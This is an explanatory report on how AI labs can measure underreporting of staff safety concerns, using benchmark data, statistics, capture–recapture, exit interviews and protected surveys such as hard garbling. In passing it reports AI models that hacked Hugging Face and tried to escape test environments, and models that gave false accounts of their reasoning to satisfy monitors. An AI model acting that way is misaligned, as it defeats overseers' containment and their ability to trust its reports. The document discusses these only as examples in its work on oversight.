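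Treating a low count as an achievement is still a mistake. In NAVEX's *Research*, Stubben and Welch say compliance officers told them that many executive teams aimed for zero reports, which a company can easily reach by never telling staff that the system exists. A low count can even accompany more wrongdoing. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* describes a 2023 laboratory experiment in which punishment for misconduct was mild and hesitant. Almost nobody reported, and misconduct was more common with a reporting system than without one.

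### What the NAVEX benchmark can tell a lab

The median organisation using NAVEX's reporting systems received 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025, a record, up from 1.57 the year before. The data cover 4,052 organisations, and the middle half received between about 0.7 and 4.4 reports per 100 employees. NAVEX sells these systems, so it benefits if companies believe that a high number of reports is a sign of a healthy system, though it says there are no "right" outcomes in benchmarking data.

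The median depends heavily on what organisations log. Those that tracked every reporting route had a median of 2.36, compared with 1.06 for those that tracked only the web form and hotline, though some of that gap may reflect other differences between the two groups. NAVEX also excludes organisations with fewer than ten reports in the year, so one with 500 staff needs a rate of at least 2 per 100 to be included. This probably helps explain why organisations with under 2,500 staff had a median of about 3.3, while every larger size group had a median close to 1. About 11% of the reports came from outsiders such as suppliers and customers, although the rate is calculated per employee.

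The bigger problem for an AI lab is that few of the reports are about product safety. Nearly half concerned workplace conduct, such as discrimination or incivility, and the industries with the most data were retail and health care. "Product quality and safety", probably the closest category to a concern about a model, made up 0.7% of reports. At the median reporting rate, a company with 1,000 staff would get about one such report every nine years.

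A typical hotline report is an accusation that someone broke a rule. Technical dissent is usually a claim that a decision is wrong, often with nobody at fault, and researchers tend to debate it in meetings. A lab that logged every serious objection in its launch reviews might have 20 reports per 100 staff and still be healthy. Another lab could match NAVEX's median with complaints about pay and rude managers, and have no safety reports. A lab can reasonably compare its misconduct reports with NAVEX's figures, but its own earlier years are a better baseline for safety concerns.

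### Sixteen reports one year, ten the next

Suppose a lab logs 16 safety reports one year and 10 the next, with the same number of staff (these and all the figures below are invented). A drop of 37.5% sounds alarming. To see whether it could be chance, assume that nothing has changed. Each of the 26 reports was then equally likely to arrive in either year, as if someone had tossed a coin for each one. The chance of at least 16 landing in the same year, whichever year that is, is

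2 × P(X ≥ 16) ≈ 0.33, where X is the number of heads in 26 tosses

Chance alone would therefore produce a change at least this big about a third of the time. Half of those changes would be falls, so the chance of a fall at least this big is about 16%.

Willingness to report may still have changed. The count fell from 16 in the first year to 10 in the second, a ratio of 0.625. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is about √(1/16 + 1/10) ≈ 0.40, which gives a 95% interval for the ratio of roughly 0.28 to 1.38. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a 72% fall in willingness to report to a 38% rise.

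Starting from 16 reports, the count would have to drop to 5 before the two-sided probability fell below the usual 5% threshold. If fear cut reporting in half, this test would miss it more often than not. With ten times as many reports, a drop from 160 to 100 would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. Few labs are likely to have that many safety reports unless they log objections from meetings, so it may help to compare periods of two or three years.

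The coin-toss calculation also assumes that reports arrive independently. If 7 of the first year's 16 reports were about one troubled launch, and every other report in both years was about a separate problem, then the log contains 10 issues in each year and the whole fall in reports comes from that launch.

A lab that tracks many measures will also see false alarms. If it tests seven unrelated measures at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. A board can still ask about a drop that isn't statistically significant, and with only 26 reports it can read them all.

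### Adjusting for growth and a new log

Now suppose the lab's average staff grew from 1,000 to 1,500 between the two years, so the reporting rate fell from 1.6 per 100 staff to 0.67. The first year had 40% of the total staff-years, so if willingness to report had stayed the same, it would be expected to have 40% of the 26 reports, or 10.4. It had 16. The chance of a result at least that unlikely is about 3%, which makes the fall fairly convincing, whereas the same drop in reports would be unremarkable if staff numbers hadn't changed.

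But the answer depends on whom the lab hired. If all 500 new people work in sales and never see a test result, the number of staff who could notice a problem hasn't changed, and the probability goes back to 33%. The lab should also calculate a rate for the teams that build, test and release models. It should use average headcount over the year, because a year-end figure at a fast-growing lab includes people who have just arrived.

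Suppose that in the second year the lab also began to log objections from launch reviews, and 18 came in.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All logged reports | 16 | 28 |
| From launch reviews | Not logged | 18 |
| From the original routes | 16 | 10 |
| Average staff | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| All logged reports per 100 staff | 1.6 | 1.87 |
| Reports from the original routes per 100 staff | 1.6 | 0.67 |

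The overall rate rose by 17%, while the rate for the original routes fell by 58%. Neither comparison is quite fair. Some of the 18 people who objected in launch reviews might have used the reporting line if the lab had still been logging only the original routes. The original routes would have needed 24 reports to keep the old rate of 1.6, so 14 of the 18 would have to have switched from those routes.

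If the lab still has the first year's launch-review minutes, an analyst could count the objections in them using the new rule, rather than guess. If they contain 20 objections, the totals for all routes become 36 reports from 1,000 staff in the first year and 28 from 1,500 in the second, a fall from 3.6 to 1.87 per 100 staff. Chance would produce a difference that large only about 1% of the time, and people switching between these routes could not explain it. If the first year's minutes were less thorough than the second's, the true fall was even bigger.

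## Estimating how many concerns go unreported

A log contains only the concerns that staff chose to raise and someone wrote down. To find out how many are missing, a lab needs a second source of information that doesn't depend on the same choices. It can then estimate its *capture rate*, the share of all reportable concerns that reach the log. The imaginary lab with 200 concerns and 30 logged reports had a capture rate of 15%, but a real lab would know about only the 30 that were logged.

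### Why silence can mean that threats are working

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) describes the problem as a game between leadership, a manager and a worker. Leadership wants to stop the manager from misbehaving. The worker sees what the manager does and can report it, but can't prove it. The manager can threaten to punish the worker if leadership steps in. If no report arrives, leadership can't tell whether the manager has behaved well or the threat has worked.

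Suppose leadership investigates every report and never investigates without one. The manager then knows from any investigation that the worker has reported, and can threaten to retaliate if that happens. If the worker believes the threat, they stay silent and the manager never has to carry it out. Investigating only in response to reports can therefore leave leadership with no reports at all.

The remedy is to weaken the link between reports and investigations, for example by sometimes investigating when nobody has complained. A manager who has threatened to punish the worker after any investigation may have to punish someone who kept quiet, which is burdensome and risky. The worker also has less reason to stay silent, since silence no longer guarantees that they will avoid punishment.

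Suppose a lab has 100 teams, 10 of which have produced a report. (The lab figures in this and later examples are invented.) If leadership investigates only those 10, every manager under investigation knows that someone reported. If it also investigates 30 of the other 90 teams at random, the chance that a given investigation followed a report is 10 in 40, or 25%, but the lab has to carry out 30 extra investigations. Ignoring some reports would also hide who had complained, but a lab could hardly ignore a warning about a dangerous model.

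Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that leadership can learn from reports it can't verify, as long as it accounts for how its own policy affects what people report. A lab could introduce random reviews in half of its teams and compare how much each half reports. If the teams with reviews reported more, threats had probably been suppressing reports, although staff might also have reported more because they took the reviews as a sign that leadership cared.

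Waiting for several complaints before acting can make things worse. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) finds, in a related model, that when the authorities add up accusations against one person and the punishment is severe, the accusations can become almost worthless as evidence. One reason is that offenders have an incentive to limit their offences, so a witness to one offence can expect to be the only accuser.

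Both models are about misconduct, but a manager who badly wants a launch to go ahead may have much the same interest in keeping people quiet about a safety concern, even if nobody is accused of wrongdoing.

### Independent review of incidents

A second source is the organisation's own working records, if people who weren't involved read them. Hospitals have tried this on a large scale. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding harm to patients at three large US hospitals, all with well-established safety programmes. Trained reviewers searched 795 patient records from October 2004 for "triggers", such as an abnormal lab result or the use of an antidote. When they found one, they investigated whether the patient had been harmed, and a doctor checked their conclusion.

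This method found 354 cases of harm. An automated scan of the codes that hospitals assign when patients leave found 35. The hospitals' reporting systems, which depend on staff coming forward, contained 4, or 1% of the 393 cases found in total.

Staff did not necessarily hide the other 99%. Classen and colleagues counted any unintended physical injury that medical care had contributed to and that needed further care or caused death, without judging whether anyone could have prevented it. Staff probably saw many of these injuries as ordinary complications.

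*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a study by the inspector general of the US health department, examined why reports were missing. The inspector general took cases of harm from a national sample of patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, and asked the hospitals for any incident reports about them. Staff had reported an estimated 14% of the cases. Hospital administrators said that another 61% were events staff did not see as reportable, and the remaining 25% were events staff usually reported but had not this time.

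Unclear definitions therefore seem to have caused most of the silence. Fear may explain part of the 25%, but so may a busy shift, and a frightened nurse is unlikely to confide in administrators. Severity did not ensure a report either. According to AHRQ PSNet's summary of the study (2012), staff reported none of the "never events", which are grave errors that should not happen at all. Fear does matter in some hospitals. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* identifies punitive workplaces as a major deterrent, along with heavy workloads and a lack of feedback.

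The inspector general repeated the exercise in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in 2025, and found that hospitals had missed about half. This figure isn't comparable with the 86% missed in the earlier study, though TechTarget treats it as an improvement, because the later study also counted events recorded in hospitals' other surveillance systems as captured. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that it was unclear whether hospitals had captured a further 16% of events. In 46% of the missed cases, staff hadn't considered the event to be harm.

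An AI lab could ask outsiders to review a random sample of launches in the same way. Their triggers might include a test rerun after a bad result, an exception to a safety threshold, or a feature withdrawn soon after release. They would then check the log for an earlier report of each problem they confirmed. Suppose they find 30 problems and the log has reports about 6, or 20%. This understates the capture rate if some problems went unnoticed, because staff could not have had concerns about those. If staff noticed only 15 of the 30, the capture rate is 6 out of 15, or 40%.

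Such reviews are slow and expensive. Hospital reviewers often can't question the people involved, as *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* points out. A lab can usually question them if it starts soon enough, and it needs to because documents seldom show who noticed what.

### Capture–recapture

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing some, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. Capture–recapture applies the same reasoning to any two incomplete lists. For example, *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* matched official records of deaths in 2015 with a list compiled from news coverage. Officials had classified only about 45% of the matched deaths as the result of police action.

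Suppose a lab's log contains 40 concerns, confidential interviews with staff turn up 50, and 10 are in both. Of the 50 concerns from the interviews, 20% had reached the log. If the log contains the same share of the concerns that the interviewers missed, then 40 is 20% of the total:

40 × 50 / 10 = 200

| | In the interviews | Not in the interviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the log | 10 | 30 | 40 |
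| Not in the log | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The lab can observe every cell except the 120 and the totals that include it. The 120 comes from 30 × 40 / 10. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* used the same formula to estimate how many deaths were in neither official nor church records.

With only 10 concerns in both lists, the total of 200 is rough. Its standard error is about

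√(40 × 50 × 30 × 40 / 10³) ≈ 49

so a 95% interval runs from roughly 100 to 300 concerns, and the capture rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 40%.

The calculation also assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that a concern in the log is neither more nor less likely than any other to come up in an interview. This could easily be false. Outspoken people may both file reports and talk freely to interviewers, while cautious people do neither:

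| Concerns held by | All concerns | In the log | In the interviews | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outspoken staff | 50 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Cautious staff | 300 | 20 | 30 | 2 |
| Total | 350 | 40 | 50 | 10 |

The lab would see the same 40, 50 and 10 as before and again estimate 200 concerns, but there are actually 350, so the true capture rate is 11%. Differences in severity can have the same effect. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* warns that severe cases of disease are more likely to be notified, which would make both lists look more complete than they are. At a lab, people would be more likely to report a serious flaw and to mention it in an interview.

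The estimate can also be too high. Staff who have filed a report may feel they have done enough and decline an interview, while those who kept quiet may welcome the chance to talk in private. If a lab had 100 concerns, with 40 reported and 50 raised in interviews, the two lists would share 20 if they were independent. If they shared only 10 because people who had reported declined interviews, the lab would estimate 200 concerns, twice the true number, and a capture rate of 20% instead of 40%.

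Which error is more likely depends on how much staff trust the interviewers. If staff who are afraid to use the log also avoid the interviewers, the 20% figure is too high. Either way, the two lists together contain 80 different concerns, so the log can't have captured more than half of all concerns.

Two lists alone can't show whether they are independent, so *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources. The lab could add a review of launch files. Suppose the review finds 20 concerns, of which 8 are in the log and 8 came up in interviews. If the log and the interviews were independent, about 3 of the 20 would be in both. If 6 are, both sources are probably picking up concerns that come from outspoken people or involve serious problems, and the lab should raise its estimate of the total. But launch files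 may favour the same people and problems, so even three lists can't establish whether the log and the interviews are independent.

The lists must be matched carefully, because missed matches inflate the estimate. *The use of capture-recapture methods to provide better estimates of the burden of norovirus outbreaks from seafood in England* matched outbreaks by date, place and the name of the establishment. Concerns are harder to match, because two workers can raise the same problem separately. The interviewer should ask each person whether they reported the concern, to whom and when, so that an outside assessor can search the log for it. If the assessor overlooked 4 of the 10 matches, the estimated total would rise from 200 to 333.

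Despite its weaknesses, the method can help show whether a fall in logged reports means fewer concerns or less reporting. Suppose the log shrinks from 40 concerns to 24 the following year. If staff again mention 50 concerns in interviews and 6 of them are in the log, the estimated total is still 200 and the capture rate has fallen to 12%. If they mention 30 and 6 are in the log, the estimated total has dropped to 120 and the capture rate is still 20%. Only the first result would fit a chilling effect. With so few matches, though, chance could easily produce a change from 20% to 12%, so a lab would want several years of interviews or much longer lists. The interviews also need to cover similar staff and ask the same questions each year.

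### Tracing what people knew before an incident

After an incident, an investigator can ask who knew beforehand and what they did about it. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for instance, an investigator could have asked which staff had already seen a model try to escape its test environment.

The first job is to list everyone who had access to the relevant evidence, including people who have since changed teams. The investigator then interviews them separately, with a promise that nobody will suffer for having kept quiet, and checks their answers against messages and the log. Suppose a lab does this for five incidents:

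| | People | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the relevant evidence | 60 | |
| Recognised a safety problem | 24 | 40% |
| Told someone with the power to act | 9 | 37.5% |
| Have a report in the log | 4 | 44% |

The capture rate is 4 out of 24, or about 17%. Unlike capture–recapture, tracing also shows what happened to the other 20 concerns. Here, 15 people told nobody who could act, and 5 told someone who could, but no one logged the concern. The investigator can ask the 15 why. Perhaps 6 assumed that a colleague had reported it, 4 wanted better evidence first, 3 were afraid and 2 thought it was pointless. Better protection from retaliation would then directly address the reason given by only 3 of the 15.

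People asked about their concerns after an incident may remember being more worried than they were, because they know how it turned out. Others may deny having noticed anything, because it is embarrassing to have seen a disaster coming and done nothing. Messages from the time are better evidence than either kind of account.

Looking only at incidents also makes reporting seem rarer than it is, because a successful report prevents the incident. For example, suppose staff notice 100 problems and report 50. The lab fixes 40 of those in time, but the other 10 lead to incidents, as do all 50 unreported problems. Staff had reported the problems behind only 10 of the 60 incidents, so the lab would estimate a reporting rate of 17% when the true rate is 50%. Including near misses would reduce this error if the lab can learn about them without relying on reports.

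### Asking people who leave

People who are leaving have less to lose from being honest. Exit interviewers can ask them whether they had a safety concern in the past year, whether they reported it, and what they expected to happen if they did. Interviewers should ask everyone the same questions, including people who leave on good terms for a better job.

Some people who leave still have reasons to be careful about what they say. They may own shares in the company, need a reference or hope to return, and many who left OpenAI before May 2024 would have had a non-disparagement agreement to consider. An outside interviewer who calls six months later may hear more than HR does in someone's last week, though some people won't respond by then.

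The rate of unreported concerns among people who leave is also a poor estimate of the rate among those who stay. Suppose 100 of a lab's 1,000 staff leave in a year, and 30 of them say they had a concern they never reported. Applying that 30% to all staff gives an estimate of 300 people. But if only 5% of the 900 who stayed had an unreported concern, the real number is 30 + 45 = 75. Exit interviews are more useful as another list for capture–recapture, or for finding problems that nobody else has mentioned.

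Exit interviews may also miss concerns that built up slowly. Jacob Coxon said his decision to leave Anthropic was "mostly a gradual emotional thing", according to The Irish Times. Someone who leaves that way may have no single unreported problem to describe, so the interviewer should ask about particular launches and tests as well as reasons for leaving.

### What staff said outside formal channels in 2026

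Staff at AI labs voiced a lot of worry outside formal channels in 2026. They may have avoided internal channels out of fear. But people who are very afraid of their employer don't usually contradict it in public, so open dissent could also mean that fear was limited.

The largest example was a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Signing it was hardly rebellious, since Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. One of the signatories' main arguments, as Shivam explains in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, was that no company could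 realistically slow down alone. Complaining to a manager would not have got them what they wanted, so they were not avoiding an internal channel by signing.

Even so, many signatories withheld their names. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from the first day, has 1,134 signatories, 267 (24%) of them anonymous. Some may have feared their employers, but others may have wanted to avoid strangers online or arguments with friends. Nor do the 76% who gave their names prove that signatories felt safe from retaliation, because signing takes little courage when your boss has also signed. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired that October, guessed that signatories made up 8–10% of staff at the leading labs. She signed by name, but so did OpenAI's chief scientist, so signing alone is unlikely to explain her dismissal.

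Some staff went further and stated their own views publicly. Seventy signatories left public comments, and in September a few researchers, including Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind, said under their own names that AI might kill everyone. Before OpenAI fired him along with Wang, Tomek Korbak posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so (quoted by thezvi). His post is good evidence that he felt safe at the time. Sworn testimony, such as Rosie Campbell's in the Musk lawsuit in May, is more formal, but lawyers choose the questions, and Campbell had already left OpenAI.

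Private group chats are harder to interpret. After Coxon resigned, an Anthropic employee wrote in one that his warning was "what we've all been saying", according to The Irish Times. That suggests the worry was common among people in the chat, but it doesn't show whether any of them had told an executive. The newspaper also quotes Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, who said people had long kept quiet in public for fear of seeming "too alarmist, too extreme". That is a fear of what others would think rather than of dismissal, and he was describing staff as an outsider. Labs should not monitor private chats to measure any of this, because that would give staff a new reason to be afraid.

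In November, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who said that many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Employees also said they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The sources' anonymity is weak evidence of fear of internal reporting, because discussing unreleased models with a journalist would probably breach confidentiality rules at any lab. The sources also described internal debates, so at least some people were raising the issue at work.

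Together, these four signals make it unlikely that fear was keeping staff quiet about AI risk in general. But general concerns about AI risk are the safest kind to voice, because many of the labs' leaders say they share them. Telling a particular manager that next week's launch rests on a bad test is harder, and none of the signals shows how often staff did that.

An outside assessor could learn more by treating public statements as another list and checking whether the lab's log contained each specific claim before it became public. One such claim is Mills's report that some models give a false account of their reasoning to satisfy monitors. If 9 of 12 claims were already in the log, staff had mostly reported internally before going public, and they more likely went public because internal reporting seemed futile than because they feared retaliation. If only 2 were, the log was missing concerns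 that staff were willing to make public, either because nobody had reported them internally or because nobody had logged the reports. The assessor should not help identify who spoke publicly, because staff who suspect a leak inquiry will stop talking to the assessor too.

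## Asking staff in confidence

Staff who would never log a concern may still admit in a survey that they kept one to themselves. A survey can therefore estimate what share of staff notice a problem and what share of those raise it, neither of which a log can show. The lab can also use it to ask those who kept quiet why they did. But people who are afraid to report may be just as afraid to say so in a survey, so the lab has to protect their answers as well as choose its questions carefully.

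### What to ask

Each question should measure one thing. Staff who disagree with the statement "I can report concerns safely and the lab will act on them" may fear retaliation or may expect the lab to do nothing. The following questions measure the two separately.

| What it measures | Question |
|---|---|
| Noticing | In the past six months, did you see anything at work that you believed could cause serious harm or broke the lab's safety commitments? |
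| Raising | Think of the most serious case. Did you tell anyone with the power to act on it? |
| Expected punishment | If you reported a concern like that next week, how likely is it that you would be worse off at work a year later? |
| Expected futility | How likely is it that someone would look into your report properly? |
| Knowledge of the channels | Which of these could you use to report a concern about your own manager? |

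Everyone should answer the two "how likely" questions, on a scale from 0 to 100%, because people who haven't seen a problem yet may see one next month. "Worse off" is deliberately vague so that it covers lost projects and less favorable reviews, which many people wouldn't call retaliation. The list of channels for the last question should include one that doesn't exist, to show how many people are guessing. Anyone who saw a problem and told nobody should also get a list of possible reasons, including harmless ones such as "a colleague had already reported it".

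Many staff surveys ask instead, "Would you feel comfortable raising a safety concern?" In an invented example, 320 of 400 respondents (80%) say they would. Only 60 of the 400 saw a concern in the past six months, and 24 of those 60 (40%) raised it. The other 340 were guessing how they would behave, and there are so many of them that the survey could show 80% even if none of the 60 felt comfortable. They may also guess wrongly, since Oelrich's survey suggested that people underestimate how much fear will affect a real decision.

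Asking staff about real events also helps explain why the number of reports changes. Suppose that in one survey, 60 people say they saw a concern and 24 say they raised it. If 30 people in the next survey saw a concern and 12 raised it, the number of reports has halved but the share is still 40%, so there were probably fewer problems. If 60 saw one and only 12 raised it, the share has dropped to 20%, and something is keeping people quiet.

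These questions have weaknesses too. With only 60 people in the group that matters, the 40% figure has a margin of error of about 12 points. Someone who talked themselves out of a worry may honestly answer that they saw nothing. Some people will deny having kept quiet even if they trust the survey.

### Two scales from health research

In 1999, Amy Edmondson published a scale that many organisations still use to measure *psychological safety*, a team's shared belief that its members can take risks with one another, such as admitting a mistake or asking an awkward question. People rate how far they agree with seven statements about their team, such as that members can bring up tough problems, or that the team often holds mistakes against people. Some statements are positive and others negative, so a person who agrees with every statement gets a middling score.

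The scale is short, and researchers have tested it widely, so a lab could use it to find teams where people hold back concerns. But it covers only relations within a team, and at an AI lab the threat may come from outside the team. A researcher can trust all her teammates and still fear an executive who wants a launch to go ahead. The scale also has no items on reporting channels or on how reporting might harm the person who does it.

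The hospital survey of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government body, comes closer to what a lab needs. Hospitals have used it since 2004 to ask staff about the safety culture of their units. In the current version, staff rate whether colleagues speak up about things that might harm patients, whether they challenge people with more authority, and whether they are afraid to ask questions when something seems wrong. Staff also state how many safety events they have reported in the past 12 months. A lab could copy that question, but it would also need to ask how many events respondents saw.

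Most of AHRQ's questions are about "staff in this unit" rather than the respondent. People find it easier to be honest about others. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) discusses an earlier survey of garment workers in Bangladesh in which 20% said they had witnessed physical harassment at work, but only 1% said they had experienced it. Part of that gap exists because one incident can have many witnesses, so a lab can't use answers about colleagues to count unreported concerns. It can use them as a warning that staff understate how often they keep concerns to themselves.

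### Why anonymity can fail in a team of eight

An anonymous survey can still reveal who said what, even if nobody stores names. Suppose one person on a team of eight answers that they saw a serious problem and kept quiet. Their manager has only eight people to consider, and the respondent's job title or length of service may narrow that to one.

If all eight people on a team say they expect punishment for reporting, a manager who sees a result of 100% knows how each of them answered. If the lab publishes figures for a department of 30 and separately for its 22 engineers, anyone can also use subtraction to work out the figures for the other eight. And if a team's count of "yes" answers falls from three to two just after someone leaves, the drop suggests that person had answered "yes".

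A few basic protections help:

- An outside host should run the survey and keep the individual answers, under a contract that bars the lab from asking for them. Staff should be able to answer on their own devices without a company login.
- The host should set a minimum group size, and apply it to any group that a reader could work out by subtraction. Ten responses is a reasonable floor. Blind, an app for anonymous discussion among professionals, used that number when it broke down a July 2026 survey by company, according to Mint's *More than half of India's AI workers expect layoffs soon*.
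- The survey should have no free-text boxes. Besides the details of a problem, a turn of phrase that colleagues recognise can identify the writer.

Each protection has a drawback. The teams that test models for dangerous abilities may be among the smallest in the lab, so a minimum group size of ten could hide the answers of the people most likely to have a concern. The host can combine results from several small teams that report to different managers, or from two or three rounds of the survey. Without free text, respondents can't describe an urgent danger, so the last page should explain how to use the reporting line.

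The host should also describe the protection accurately. If each person gets a personal link, to stop anyone answering twice, the survey is confidential but not anonymous, because somebody could in principle match answers to names. Staff at an AI lab are likely to notice if such a survey is called anonymous.

### List experiments

Even a careful host can suffer a leak or receive a court order. Some survey techniques protect people by ensuring that no individual answer reveals anything for certain.

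In a *list experiment*, the host splits staff at random into two halves. People in one half see four harmless statements, such as "I changed teams this year" and "I attended a launch review", and say only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one: "In the past six months I kept quiet about a safety concern because I feared the consequences." Suppose the averages are 1.8 and 2.1. The halves should be alike in every other way, so the difference comes from the extra statement:

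2.1 − 1.8 = 0.3, or 30% of staff

Staff don't reveal which statements apply to them unless they answer "five", which means that all five do. The harmless statements should therefore be ones that rarely all apply to the same person.

The trouble is that the harmless statements add a lot of noise. If individual counts have a standard deviation of about 1, which is typical for a list this short, and 200 people are in each half, the standard error of the difference is

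√(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1

The 95% interval then runs from about 10% to 50%, so the lab would learn little more than that some people had kept quiet.

List experiments also rely on respondents to follow the instructions, as does an older technique called *randomised response*, in which each person privately rolls a die, says "yes" if it lands on one or two, and otherwise tells the truth. A "yes" might mean only a low roll, so it isn't incriminating. But a nervous person who rolls a one can say "no" anyway, and if many do so, the remaining "yes" answers become incriminating again. Boudreau and colleagues cite research showing that respondents often break the rules of both techniques in this way. They add that a manager could tell staff to give the smallest plausible number in a list experiment.

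### Hard garbling

*Hard garbling* takes the randomness out of the respondent's hands. The survey software records every "yes" as "yes", but it also records a known share of "no" answers as "yes". Suppose that share is 20% and the lab sees 36% "yes" answers. The true share is

(0.36 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.20, or 20%

For example, if 200 of 1,000 staff say "yes" and 800 say "no", the software changes 160 of the "no" answers to "yes", making 360 "yes" answers in total.

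If the records leaked, a manager who saw a "yes" beside someone's name could not be sure that the person had said it. Of the 360 recorded "yes" answers, 200 are real, so the chance that any one of them is real is 56%. The protection is much stronger when fewer staff say "yes". If only 5% had, there would be 50 real "yes" answers and 190 false ones, and the chance would be 21%. A recorded "no" is always real, but it would not get anyone into trouble.

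The main drawback is that someone who answered "no" can end up with a "yes" beside their name. Respondents also have to trust that the software does what the host promises. An outside host that repeats the survey every year can build that trust, and a lab's technical staff might also want to inspect the code.

### Evidence that garbling works

In *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, Chassang and Zehnder (2024) compared these methods in laboratory experiments where an honest report could bring retaliation. In theory, randomised response should do no better than a direct question, because people who fear retaliation will ignore the die. Hard garbling should do better, because it produces false "yes" answers whatever people answer. According to the notes to their data, they ran the experiments in 2015 with 720 undergraduates in Lausanne, in 36 sessions of about 90 minutes.

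Hard garbling drew out more information than direct questions. Randomised response also worked better than the theory predicted, and a few false accusations slightly biased the results. When participants in further sessions could learn from other people's experience, their behaviour moved towards what the theory predicted. Chassang and Zehnder concluded that organisations can't rely on randomised response for regular use, since staff who take the same survey every year will learn how to get round it.

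Boudreau and colleagues tested garbling on people with more to fear than students playing for a few francs. In a phone survey of 2,245 workers at two Bangladeshi garment factories, interviewers asked whether the worker's line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The researchers randomly assigned workers to direct questions or to hard garbling at a rate of 20%. They also varied whether the interviewer spent time building rapport and whether the survey asked for the worker's team and supervisor.

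| In the past year | Said so when asked directly | Said so under hard garbling | Told the factory, by direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 8.7% | 13.5% | 3.7% |
| Physical harassment | 1.9% | 5.7% | 1.0% |
| Sexual harassment | 2.8% | 7.7% | 1.9% |

Compared with the plainest version of the direct survey, garbling raised reports of threats by 45%, sexual harassment by 271% and physical harassment by 290%. The last two percentages are so large partly because the starting rates were under 2%. Each increase was between four and five percentage points.

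The last column gives a rough estimate of the factories' capture rate. If everyone who had used an internal channel was also willing to admit the harassment when asked directly, those channels had picked up about 27% of the workers who disclosed threats under garbling, 24% of those who disclosed sexual harassment and 17% of those who disclosed physical harassment. The true rates may be lower, because some victims probably said "no" even under garbling.

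Building rapport and leaving out questions about the team made no clear difference, but this doesn't show that a lab can safely ask which team people are on. The researchers got the workers' phone numbers from the company's HR department, so respondents had reason to think they could be identified even without the team questions. The estimates were also imprecise, and one gave weak evidence that leaving out the team questions increases reports of physical harassment.

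The script for the garbled survey included extra reassurance, telling workers that the system made it "safe to report an issue", and they may have responded to that instead of the garbling. To test this, Boudreau and colleagues looked at another sensitive question, about supervisors who blocked requests for leave. Interviewers asked everyone this question directly, straight after the garbled one. If workers in the garbled group had simply come to trust the interviewer more, they would have been more likely to say "yes" to it, but they were not. Confusion could also explain the results, since 8.8% of the garbled group got at least one question about the method wrong. But the effects stayed large when the researchers counted all those people as having answered "no".

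The researchers have since found the same effect in two smaller surveys. *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for a bigger trial that would give both groups reassurance as similar as possible and compare garbling rates of 20% and 1%. The researchers also planned to ask about fatal accidents at the factories, and to check the answers against newspaper reports to see whether garbling leads people to say "yes" when the truth is "no". The interviews were due to finish in early 2026, but no results appear to be public.

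At a garbling rate of 1%, a leaked "yes" would be real about 96% of the time if 20% of staff had said "yes", so garbling would give them almost no protection. If workers report just as much at 1% as at higher rates, they are probably responding mostly to the feeling of deniability. A lab could then garble fewer answers, but its staff would have less protection than they might assume.

A safety concern differs from harassment in ways that could change the size of the effect. Someone whose supervisor hit them knows that it happened, but a researcher may be unsure whether a strange test result is a danger, and garbling doesn't resolve that doubt. Garbling also can't help with futility, because a person who thinks reporting is pointless may be willing to say so in a survey without garbling.

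### What garbling costs a small lab

Any technique that adds noise needs more respondents. The host can limit how many more by fixing the number of false answers in advance. With 200 respondents, it would pick 40 at random and record "yes" for them whatever they say. The lab loses those 40 answers but learns exactly what share of the other 160 said "yes". If the software instead makes a separate random choice for each person, the number of false answers is uncertain and the estimate is less precise.

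The following figures assume that the true share is 20% and that everyone answers honestly. They also assume that respondents are a random sample of a much larger workforce, so a lab that hears from most of its staff would get a somewhat more precise estimate.

| Method | Margin of error with 200 respondents | Respondents needed for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 5.5 points | 250 |
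| Hard garbling, fixed number of false answers | 6.2 points | 310 |
| Hard garbling, separate random choices | 8.3 points | 550 |
| List experiment | 28 points | 6,150 |

A list experiment could not give a lab with 1,000 staff an estimate accurate to within 5 percentage points, even if everyone took part. Hard garbling with a fixed number is more practical because it needs only a quarter more respondents than a direct question.

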